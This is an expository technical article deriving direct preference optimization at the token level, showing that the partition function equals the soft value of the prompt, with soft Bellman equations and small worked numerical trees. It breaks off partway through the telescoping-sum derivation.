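# The partition function as the soft value of the starting state in token-level derivations of direct preference optimization

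## Preference training, the normalizer and text generation as a sequence of choices

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. DPO adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, using a loss about as simple as an ordinary classifier's.

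The derivation of that loss uses a normalizer, or partition function, Z(x), that nobody can compute in practice. It drops out in the last step, so training a model doesn't require computing it. In 2024 a partly overlapping group of researchers derived the same loss by treating each token of a response as a separate choice. In their version, the normalizer measures how much a prompt is worth as a starting point for writing.

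### A language model as a policy

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate a response, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of token probabilities, which Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write in this form:

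π(y|x) = π(y_0|x) · π(y_1|x, y_0) · π(y_2|x, y_0, y_1) · …

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) already treated a language model as a policy when they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on human comparisons.

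Preference training involves two policies. One changes as training proceeds. The other, the reference model π_ref, stays fixed, and is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, just before preference training began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the changing policy has moved from the fixed one:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

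The formula averages the log-ratio log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses y drawn from the policy π. This log-ratio is the logarithm of how many times likelier the response is under π than under π_ref. The average is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. All logarithms here are natural.

RLHF and DPO share one objective. Given a reward r(x,y) that scores each response, find the policy that maximises

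expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is a positive number that sets how strongly departures from the reference model count against the policy. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves the optimizer freer to chase reward.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. The reward model learned from samples of the original language model, so its scores become unreliable for text that looks very different from those samples. The penalty also keeps the policy's output varied. In their style tasks, the labelers judged style, while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

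To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, "No", "Yes" and "Yes gladly", to which the reference model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Let β be 1, and let the rewards be the logarithms of 1, 2 and 4, which are about 0, 0.69 and 1.39. A policy that always answers "Yes gladly" gets the top reward of 1.39, but its divergence from the reference model is log 4, also 1.39, so it scores 0 on the objective. The reference model has no divergence penalty and scores 0.52. The best policy must lie between these two.

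### From comparisons to rewards

The developer is not given the reward r. People find it hard to score responses numerically. Ziegler and colleagues reported that labelers in early experiments could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons proved almost as useful. Comparisons are noisy too. When these researchers themselves picked the best of four samples, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

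The usual way to get from noisy comparisons to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward and that the probability of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference:

p(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 1/2. In the small example, "Yes gladly" beats "No" with probability σ(1.39) = 0.8, and "Yes" beats "No" with probability σ(0.69) = 2/3.

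In RLHF, developers fit a reward model by making the observed choices as likely as possible under this formula, then run reinforcement learning against its scores. DPO uses the same formula without fitting a separate reward model.

### The derivation of 2023

The original derivation treats a complete response as one action. Fix a prompt x. Because the KL divergence is itself an average over responses drawn from π, the objective for this prompt is the average of

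r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Now build a new policy by reweighting the reference model. Multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r(x,y)/β), so that responses with high rewards gain weight, and then divide by whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

That number, Z(x), is the normalizer. It depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy being trained. It also doesn't depend on any particular response, because the sum runs over all of them.

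To see that π* solves the problem, take the logarithm of its definition and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Put the right-hand side into the objective in place of r(x,y). The π_ref terms cancel, and the objective for this prompt becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π and π* are the same policy, so π* is the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues credit this closed form to earlier work in reinforcement learning and prove it in an appendix with the steps in a slightly different order. Lambert (2025) writes out every line of the algebra in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The result assumes that π can be any distribution over responses, but a real network has finitely many parameters and can only approximate π*.

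For the small example the calculation takes one line: Z = 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 2 + 1/4 · 4 = 2.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | −0.69 |
| Yes | 1/4 | 0.69 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Yes gladly | 1/4 | 1.39 | 4 | 1/2 | 0.69 |

The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.87 and a penalty of 0.17, so it scores 0.69, higher than the reference model (0.52) or the policy that always answers "Yes gladly" (0). In every row, the reward exceeds the log-ratio by 0.69, which is log 2, the logarithm of the normalizer.

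What was new in 2023 was the use that Rafailov and colleagues made of the rearranged equation. The Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference of two rewards. Write each reward as β times a log-ratio plus β log Z(x), subtract, and the normalizer disappears, because both responses answer the same prompt:

p(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ(β log[π*(y_1|x)/π_ref(y_1|x)] − β log[π*(y_2|x)/π_ref(y_2|x)])

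In the example, "Yes gladly" and "No" have log-ratios of 0.69 and −0.69. Their difference is 1.39, which again gives a preference probability of 0.8, without using the rewards or Z.

All that remains is to replace the unknown optimum π* with a trainable network π_θ, where θ stands for its parameters, and to choose θ so that the recorded preferences become as likely as possible. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

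−log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Everything in it is computable: two networks each process two known responses. The quantity β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plays the part of a reward, and the literature calls it the implicit reward. A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

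Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert reports that several later controlled studies found reinforcement learning slightly better, but that developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives widely because they are much simpler to run.

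### Why nobody computes the normalizer

Z is a sum over every response the model could give, so it is trivial to compute with three responses but not with real text. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the vocabulary had 50,257 tokens and each continuation was 24 tokens long, so a single prompt had about 7 × 10^112 possible continuations. Modern responses are hundreds or thousands of tokens long.

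Z(x) is an average over responses from the reference model, so it could be estimated from a sample. However, the average is of exponentials, and at small β a few rare responses can dominate it, so a sample that misses them may miss most of the sum. At β = 0.1, one of the values in the 2023 experiments, a response with a reward one point higher than another's counts about 22,000 times as much. Scoring the sampled responses also requires a reward model, which DPO was designed to remove. Rafailov and colleagues said that even with a fitted reward model, estimating the partition function still takes a lot of computation, which makes the closed form hard to use directly. A loss in which Z(x) cancels is appealing because it avoids the need for this estimate.

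### Text generation as a sequence of choices

The 2023 derivation never looks inside a response. It would go through unchanged if the model picked each answer whole from an enormous menu. Language models do not generate text like that, and reinforcement learning has a standard description for problems where one choice follows another, the Markov decision process. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use the version that fits text, the token-level decision process:

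- A state s is the text so far, that is, the prompt plus the tokens generated up to that point. The starting state s_0 is normally the prompt alone.
- An action a is the next token.
- The next state is the old text with the new token appended. Chance enters only through the choice of token. Once that choice is made, there is exactly one possible next state.
- The end token leads to a terminal state, after which no further reward arrives.
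- Each choice of a token a in a state s carries a reward r(s,a), which may be zero.

Generation only adds tokens, so it cannot return to an earlier state. Only one sequence of choices leads to each state, because a state records every token in order. The states therefore form a tree with the prompt at its root, and each complete response is a single path from the root to a leaf. In chess, by contrast, different move orders can reach the same position. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, the researchers use the fact that generation cannot return to an earlier state to prove a one-to-one correspondence between rewards and optimal action values. They note that this proof does not hold for decision processes in general, where such a return may be possible.

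The small example becomes a tree with two branching points. At the prompt, the reference model gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 1/2 each. After "Yes", it either ends the response or continues with "gladly", with probability 1/2 each. After "No" or "Yes gladly", the end token is certain. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the values in the table: 1/2 for "No", 1/4 for "Yes" and 1/4 for "Yes gladly".

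Many reinforcement-learning problems discount later rewards. Because text generation ends, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) set the discount factor to one in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, so every reward counts in full wherever it falls in the response. Han and Hu assume that generation stops with probability one, which developers enforce in practice with a maximum length.

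The Bradley–Terry model carries over with one change. The reward of a response becomes its return, the sum of the rewards along its path, and the preference probability is σ of the difference between two returns. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, state the underlying assumption that one can split the reward of a response into token rewards that add up to it. Such a split always exists, because one can put the whole reward on the end token and zero everywhere else, as Han and Hu do. It is harder to tell whether any other split reflects which tokens made a response good.

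### The mismatch between the two views

By 2024, people usually described RLHF as a problem with a single action, but the software worked token by token. Lambert's comparison with standard reinforcement learning lists the whole completion as the action, a reward for the whole response, and typically no state transitions, which the literature calls a bandit problem. PPO, however, needs a learning signal for each token, while the reward model supplies one number per response. In the practice Shen and colleagues describe, every token receives a penalty of β times its log-ratio, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. A second network, the critic, estimates how well a partial response is likely to turn out, and the algorithm uses these estimates to assign credit to earlier tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same division as normal practice.

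The objective is the same whether the whole response or each token counts as an action. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the penalties on the tokens add up to β times the log-ratio of the whole response. When the whole response is one action, its value is its reward, but the value of a single token depends on what comes after it. In the small example, the token "Yes" has no reward of its own, and its value depends on whether "gladly" follows. PPO uses a critic to handle this. The 2023 derivation of DPO has no equivalent and gives no reason to treat the log-ratio of an individual token as meaningful.

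Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took this as their starting point. DPO solves the same problem as RLHF, they observed, yet it rested on a one-action argument while the reinforcement learning it replaced ran on tokens, and it was unclear whether DPO could apply to sequences in the same way. So they derived the DPO loss again inside the token-level decision process. (Their recap of the 2023 result contains slips. It leaves β out of the exponent and prints the last term of the reward equation as −Z(x) instead of +β log Z(x). The equations in the 2023 paper are the correct ones.)

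Their argument comes down to three claims:

1. The normalizer is a value. β log Z(x) equals the soft value of the prompt, the most that any policy can expect to collect from there in future reward after paying the KL penalty.
2. The log-ratios telescope. Add up β times the optimal policy's log-ratios, token by token along a response, and the values of all the intermediate states cancel, which leaves the return minus the value of the starting state. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) contains the same identity for deterministic generation.
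3. The shared start cancels. Two responses to the same prompt have the same starting value, so it vanishes from the difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses, and the DPO loss comes out as before.

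## Why the normalizer equals the soft value of the prompt

The normalizer Z(x) is a sum over complete responses, while the soft value V*(s_0) is the result of an optimization. To prove that V*(s_0) = β log Z(x), one first computes the soft values of almost finished texts, then works back toward the prompt one token at a time.

### The soft Bellman equations

Take any policy π and any unfinished text s. From s onward, the policy collects the reward for each token and pays, at each step, β times the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of the reference model. The expected total is the policy's soft value:

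V^π(s) = E_π[ Σ_t ( r(s_t,a_t) − β KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t)) ) ]

Here E_π is the average over the texts that π generates from s, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. At the prompt, V^π is the objective that RLHF and DPO share.

V*(s) is the largest V^π(s) over all policies. The soft action value Q*(s,a) is the best total achievable from s once the next token is a. It includes the reward for a but not the penalty for choosing it. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by starting the penalty one token later in the definition of Q* than in that of V*.

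Three equations connect these quantities:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V*(s′)

V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q*(s,a)/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/β)

Here s′ is the text s with the token a appended, and V* is zero at terminal states because no reward can follow. In reinforcement learning, a Bellman equation expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. An ordinary Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions. This version is "soft" because the second equation replaces that maximum with the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which includes every token but gives the most weight to the best ones.

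The same three equations appear in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for decision processes in general. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them for a program that builds molecules step by step and receives a reward only for the finished molecule. If the next state depends partly on chance, the expected value of V*(s′) replaces V*(s′), as in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026).

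### The best choice of a single token

Suppose that the soft action values at a state s are already known. All that remains is to choose the probabilities p(a) of the next token so as to maximise

Σ_a p(a) · [Q*(s,a) − β log(p(a)/π_ref(a|s))]

This is the whole-response problem of 2023 with tokens in place of responses and soft action values in place of rewards. The rearranged equation is now

Q*(s,a) = β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V*(s)

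and the same substitution turns the objective into

V*(s) − β KL(p ‖ π*(·|s))

As before, π* is therefore the best choice, and its score is V*(s). So V*(s) is both the constant that makes the optimal next-token probabilities add up to one and the best score available from s.

This argument can treat each state separately because a policy can set its probabilities at one state without changing them at another, and the best way to continue from a given text doesn't depend on how the text came about. *PITA* (2025) turns this into a proof by induction. It solves the problem for the last token, then assumes that the policy is optimal from some step onward and shows that the one-token solution is optimal at the step before.

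The third equation also shows how the optimal policy redistributes probability. Zhu and colleagues compare two tokens at the same state, with soft action values Q*_1 and Q*_2. The optimal policy π* multiplies each token's reference probability by a factor, and the ratio of the first token's factor to the second's is exp((Q*_1 − Q*_2)/β). Suppose a group of tokens has a total reference probability of 10%, and each has a soft action value at least 2β above that of every token outside the group. By a bound that Zhu and colleagues derive, the optimal policy gives this group a total probability of at least 45%. A token with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its soft action value.

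### A tree with four responses

In the example with "No", "Yes" and "Yes gladly", there was nothing left to decide after the first token "No". A slightly larger example has a choice on both branches. Every response is exactly two tokens long, each token is A or B, and β is 1. The reference model starts with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A, it gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. After B, it gives A 0.25 and B 0.75. The only reward comes at the end: log 4 for AA, log 2 for AB, log 5 for BA and 0 for BB.

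| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.30 | 1.386 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.462 |
| AB | 0.30 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.231 |
| BA | 0.10 | 1.609 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.192 |
| BB | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.115 |

The entries in the fifth column add up to Z = 2.6, and dividing each of them by 2.6 gives the last column. This is the calculation used in the 2023 paper that introduced direct preference optimization.

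The soft Bellman equations reach the same number from the other end. After a first A, the average of exp(reward) over the second token is

exp V*(A) = 0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 2 = 3

and after a first B it is

exp V*(B) = 0.25 · 5 + 0.75 · 1 = 2

The first token carries no reward of its own, so its soft action value is the value of the text it leads to. At the prompt, then,

exp V*(s_0) = 0.6 · 3 + 0.4 · 2 = 2.6

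which gives V*(s_0) = log 2.6 = 0.956.

The optimal policy follows from the third equation:

| State | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 9/13 ≈ 0.692 | 4/13 ≈ 0.308 |
| After A | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After B | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Multiplying along each path gives back the last column of the first table. For AA, 9/13 times 2/3 is 6/13, or 0.462.

BA has the highest reward of the four responses, yet the optimal policy begins with B less often than the reference model does. The reference model follows a first B with A only a quarter of the time, and changing this completely would incur a large divergence penalty. A policy that always answers BA has a reward of 1.609 but a divergence of log 10, or 2.303, so it scores −0.693. The reference model scores 0.785. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.109 and a divergence of 0.154, and it scores 0.956, which is V*(s_0).

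### From the last token back to the prompt

The agreement between the two calculations holds for any tree. For a state s, let c be a completion, meaning any sequence of tokens that takes s to the end of the response, and let R(c) be the sum of the rewards along it. The claim is that, at every state,

exp(V*(s)/β) = Σ_c π_ref(c|s) · exp(R(c)/β)

The right-hand side is an average over the ways the reference model might finish the text.

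The claim holds at a terminal state. The only completion there is the empty one, which has probability one and no reward, so the right-hand side is exp(0) = 1. The left-hand side is also 1 because V* is zero at a terminal state.

Now take a state s and suppose that the claim holds at every state that can come next. Divide the second Bellman equation by β, take exponentials of both sides, and replace Q*(s,a) with r(s,a) + V*(s′):

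exp(V*(s)/β) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(r(s,a)/β) · exp(V*(s′)/β)

By assumption, the last factor is a sum over completions c′ of s′. Writing that sum out gives

exp(V*(s)/β) = Σ_a Σ_c′ π_ref(a|s) · π_ref(c′|s′) · exp((r(s,a) + R(c′))/β)

Every completion of s consists of one token a followed by one completion c′ of the longer text. Its reference probability is the product of the two probabilities, and its remaining reward is the sum of the two rewards. The double sum is therefore the single sum over completions of s, and the claim holds at s as well. Since every response has a maximum length, repeating this step reaches the prompt. There the completions are whole responses, the remaining reward is the return, and the right-hand side is the definition of Z(x). So

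V*(s_0) = β log Z(x)

In the earlier example, exp V* is 1 after "No" and 1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 4 = 3 after "Yes". At the prompt it is therefore 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 3 = 2, which matches the value of Z found before.

Zhou and colleagues prove the same theorem and credit it to several earlier papers, the first from 2018. Their proof, like this one, assumes that each token leads to exactly one next state. If transitions were random, the exponential would contain an expected value, and the two sums would no longer merge. Discounting would also break this step, because a discount factor γ below one raises exp(V*(s′)/β) to the power γ, and a power of a sum isn't the sum of the powers.

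The theorem holds at every state, so each partial response has its own normalizer, and its soft value is β times the logarithm of that normalizer. This value differs from the average reward of continuations sampled from the reference model, which, according to Zhou and colleagues, two earlier methods used to steer a language model. In the tree with A and B, the reference model's average reward is 1.040 after A and 0.402 after B. Using these averages in place of the soft action values gives A a probability of 0.739 as the first token, compared with the optimal 0.692. The average undervalues B because most of B's value comes from one good continuation that the reference model seldom picks. The loss in this tree is only about 0.005, but Zhou and colleagues construct simple decision processes in which both methods provably fail to maximise the reward or to stay close to the reference model.

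### The starting value as a ceiling

Because V*(s_0) is the best attainable score, no policy can score higher than β log Z(x) on a prompt, and a policy falls short of this maximum by β times its divergence from π*. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) use this identity to derive a training objective in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies it with the basic equation of variational inference, a family of methods that use a simpler probability distribution to approximate one that is too hard to compute.

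A lemma in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, credited there to work from 2017 and 2020, divides the shortfall among the individual tokens. Without discounting, it takes this form:

V*(s) − V^π(s) = β E_π[ Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π*(·|s_t)) ]

The reference model in the tree with A and B scores 0.171 below the ceiling. The first token accounts for 0.019 of this gap. The choice after A accounts for 0.035 and the choice after B for 0.116, each weighted by how often the reference model reaches it. Most of the room for improvement is after B, where the reference model usually ends with the worst response.

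Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that the derivative of the starting value V*(s_0) with respect to the reward for a token at some state is the probability that the optimal policy reaches that state and picks that token. In the tree, adding 0.01 to the reward for AA raises V*(s_0) by about 0.0046, because the optimal policy produces AA 46% of the time.

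The soft value depends on β, and *Soft Policy Optimization* describes its two limits. As β grows, the soft value approaches the average reward under the reference model, because the penalty for departing from that model comes to outweigh the reward gained. As β shrinks toward zero, it approaches the highest reward of any response the reference model could produce. In the tree, these limits are 0.785 and 1.609.

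| β | V*(s_0) | Optimal probability of BA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.803 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.407 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 1.586 | 1.00 |

When β is large, exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β, so the logarithm of its average is close to the average reward divided by β, and multiplying by β gives the average reward. When β is small, the term with the highest reward is much larger than the others, so the result approaches that reward. The term's reference probability adds only β times its logarithm, which shrinks with β. For BA at β = 0.01, that contribution is 0.01 · log 0.1, or −0.023, which accounts for the whole gap between 1.586 and 1.609.

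Rewards that are either 1 or 0, as for a mathematics answer that is right or wrong, make the formula easier still. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) works mainly with this case and estimates V* from sampled responses. If the reference model answers correctly with probability p, the average contains only two terms:

V*(s_0) = β log(1 − p + p · exp(1/β))

At β = 0.1, the starting value is 0.77 for a prompt that the reference model answers correctly one time in ten, and 0.54 for a prompt it answers correctly one time in a hundred. If the model never answers correctly, the value is zero, and no policy restricted to the reference model's possible responses can do better.

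### Two ways of writing Q*

Readers who compare papers will find two versions of the soft Bellman equations. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues put the reference model inside the soft action value. Write their version as Q̃:

Q̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V*(s′)

V*(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q̃(s,a)/β)

π*(a|s) = exp((Q̃(s,a) − V*(s))/β)

The last two equations omit the reference probability because the first already includes it. Since exp(β log π_ref/β) is just π_ref, each term of the sum is the same as before, and so are V* and π*. Only the action values differ, by β log π_ref(a|s). In the tree with A and B, the soft action values at the prompt are 1.099 for A and 0.693 for B in the first convention, and 0.588 and −0.223 in the second. Both pairs give V*(s_0) = log 2.6. An error arises only if the conventions are mixed. For example, putting the second pair into the formula with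 π_ref in front would count the reference model twice and give log 1.4.

The second convention comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is β times the entropy, H(π) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The KL penalty splits into exactly such a bonus plus a second term:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ_a π(a|s) log π_ref(a|s)

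The second term is the average of β log π_ref(a|s) over the policy's choices, so one can treat it as an extra reward for each token. The problem then becomes a maximum-entropy problem, and the older equations apply unchanged. Conversely, if the reference model gives all actions the same probability, the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus again, apart from a constant at each step. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) accordingly calls the theory with a reference model a straightforward extension of the theory with entropy.

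The equations are much older than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues take the solution for π* from Brian Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, which used the principle of maximum causal entropy to model purposeful behaviour. Zhou and colleagues credit the soft Bellman equations to a 2008 paper by Ziebart and co-authors on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour, which is closely related to inferring one from preferences. For the version with a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues also cite work by Emanuel Todorov from 2006. In their history of the field, Blondel and colleagues list several papers from 2017 that formally established that searching for the best policy is equivalent to fitting action values to the soft Bellman equation. The 2024 paper applied these results to DPO.

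*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) proves that both conventions lead to the same optimal policy, then compares how convenient they are for training a language model. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the total. If the action value includes the reference model, the logits can represent Q̃/β, and text can be sampled from the trained model alone. Otherwise, generating text would require running the reference model as well.

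Clavier and colleagues also found a problem with the second form. If every reward is zero, the reference model is already optimal, and training should not change it. V* is then zero at every state, and Q̃(s,a) is β log π_ref(a|s). But the reference model's raw logits usually differ from its log-probabilities by some constant at each state. The constant does not affect the probabilities, but it violates the Bellman equation, so a loss that measures the violation would start changing the model anyway. They fixed this by rewriting the equation in terms of differences from the reference model's logits and values.

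### The same identity from the chain rule

Blondel and colleagues, in a paper they revised in May 2026, reach the soft Bellman equation by comparing two ways of defining a distribution over responses, without posing a problem about rewards and penalties. An energy-based model gives each complete response a score R, makes its probability proportional to exp(R), and normalizes once over all responses. An autoregressive model, the kind that generates text today, scores one token at a time and normalizes at every step. They use the chain rule of probability, which writes the probability of a sequence as a product of conditional probabilities, to convert the first kind of model into the second.

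Two tokens are enough to show the method. Set β to 1, and let the token rewards r_1 and r_2 already include log π_ref. The energy-based model gives the response the probability

p(y_1, y_2) = exp(r_1 + r_2) / Z

To find the probability of the first token alone, add up over the second. The sum of exp(r_2) over the second token is exp V(s_1), by the definition of V in the second convention, where s_1 is the text after the first token. So

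p(y_1) = exp(r_1 + V(s_1)) / Z

Dividing the probability of both tokens by the probability of the first gives the conditional probability of the second, exp(r_2 − V(s_1)). The first token's effective score is r_1 + V(s_1), as in the soft Bellman equation. The probabilities of the first token have numerators that sum to exp V(s_0) and a common denominator Z. They must sum to one, so exp V(s_0) = Z.

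Blondel and colleagues extend this to responses of any length and prove that the conversion is a bijection, so each set of token rewards corresponds to exactly one set of next-token scores and vice versa. The two models give every response the same probability. The logarithm of the energy-based model's normalizer, which is a sum over whole sequences, equals the logarithm of the converted model's normalizer for the first token, which is a sum over the vocabulary.

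This makes Z(x) easy to compute only if the next-token scores are already known. Computing rewards from those scores takes a number of operations proportional to the vocabulary size times the length of the response. Computing the scores from rewards takes a number that grows exponentially with the length, because each score includes the value of everything that could follow. The states of a language model never merge, so it can't share calculations between paths as some other sequence models do. When different paths lead to the same state, one calculation serves all of them. In a hidden Markov model that remembers only the last symbol, for example, the number of operations grows in proportion to the length.

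Blondel and colleagues tested the correspondence on synthetic language models small enough that the normalizer could be computed exactly. They trained an energy-based network that took the whole response as input and an autoregressive network that used only earlier tokens. The two reached the same minimum loss, with nearly identical loss curves, and their scores agreed after the conversion.

The result is weaker for large models. The exact correspondence assumes that the next-token scores can take any value at every state, as if stored in a table. For a network that only approximates the right scores, Blondel and colleagues bound the divergence between the two distributions by 2T times the largest error in any score, where T is the maximum length. With 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 10, which permits very different distributions. They also acknowledge that an autoregressive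 network has the harder task, because it must score the next token while accounting for all possible continuations from the earlier text alone.

### How rewards and action values determine each other

*From r to Q* (Rafailov et al., 2024) proves in Lemma 1 that rewards and optimal action values correspond one-to-one when the reference model and β are fixed.

To show that two different assignments of rewards to tokens cannot share the same action values, Rafailov and colleagues start at the leaves of the tree, where responses end, and work backward. If the assignments r and r′ differ anywhere, there is a first place on this backward walk where they do. Everything after that place has the same rewards under both, so the next state has the same soft value under both. The soft action value is the reward plus that shared value, so it must differ too. For the other direction, they start from an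 arbitrary action-value function, compute V* from it, and subtract the value of the next state to obtain the reward. (The appendix leaves out the term β log π_ref that appears in the main text. The omission is harmless, because the term is the same for both assignments.)

The backward walk needs a tree, because a loop has no state to start from. A shorter proof that the rewards are unique works without a tree. V* depends only on the action values, so the formula r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s′) recovers the rewards directly, even if states can recur. The tree is required for going from rewards to action values.

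A small loop shows what can go wrong. Suppose that at some state one action ends the process with no reward, and another returns to the same state with reward r. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2, and β is 1. The soft Bellman equation then reads

exp V* = 1/2 · exp(r) · exp V* + 1/2

For r = 0 the solution is V* = 0. For r = log 2 or more, the first term on the right is at least as large as the left-hand side, so no finite value satisfies the equation. A policy can then raise its score without limit by going round the loop more times. The usual way to guarantee a single solution is a discount factor below one, and Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier papers on the link between rewards and action values relied on it. Text generation doesn't need a discount factor because its tree has no loops and every branch ends, so the backward calculation always finishes with one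 answer.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude from the lemma that any language model's logits, even a badly trained model's, are the optimal soft action values for some reward. They add that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved. The lemma also gives no reason to expect that the reward matches what people prefer.

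## How the log-ratios add up to the return minus the starting value

Under the optimal policy, β times a token's log-ratio equals the token's reward plus the soft value after the token minus the soft value before it. Adding these amounts over a complete response cancels every soft value except the first and the last. The last is zero, so the sum is the return minus the soft value of the starting state, V*(s_0).

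### The identity for a single token

Let s_t be the text before the token a_t, and let r_t be the reward for choosing that token. The soft Bellman equations give two expressions for the soft action value. One is its definition, and the other comes from rearranging the formula for the optimal policy:

Q*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V*(s_{t+1})

Q*(s_t,a_t) = β log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + V*(s_t)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

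β log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = r_t + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

The left-hand side is the token's implicit reward under the optimal policy. As Rafailov and colleagues point out in *From r to Q*, the right-hand side is the optimal advantage, Q*(s_t,a_t) − V*(s_t), which compares the value of an action with the value of the state it is taken in. A token with zero reward can still have a positive log-ratio, because the text may have a higher value after the token than before it.

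*Soft Policy Optimization* adds a probabilistic interpretation for the case where the only reward comes at the end and is never positive. Then exp(reward/β) can be treated as the probability that a response succeeds, and a token's log-ratio is how much the token raises the log-probability of success, assuming the reference model writes the rest.

It is easy to get a sign wrong when solving this equation for the reward. The correct result is

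r_t = β log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t+1})

*SPPD* (2025) applies the identity to whole reasoning steps. The two equations it combines are correct, but it prints the two V* values in the opposite order. In the tree with A and B, for example, the first token A has no reward, its log-ratio is 0.143, and V* rises by 0.143 from the prompt to A. The correct formula gives a reward of 0.143 − 0.143 = 0, while the printed one gives 0.286.

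### Adding up a response

Suppose that a response has three tokens, a_0, a_1 and a_2, and that the last one ends it. Write ℓ_t for β times the log-ratio of token a_t. The identity holds for each token:

ℓ_0 = r_0 + V*(s_1) − V*(s_0)

ℓ_1 = r_1 + V*(s_2) − V*(s_1)
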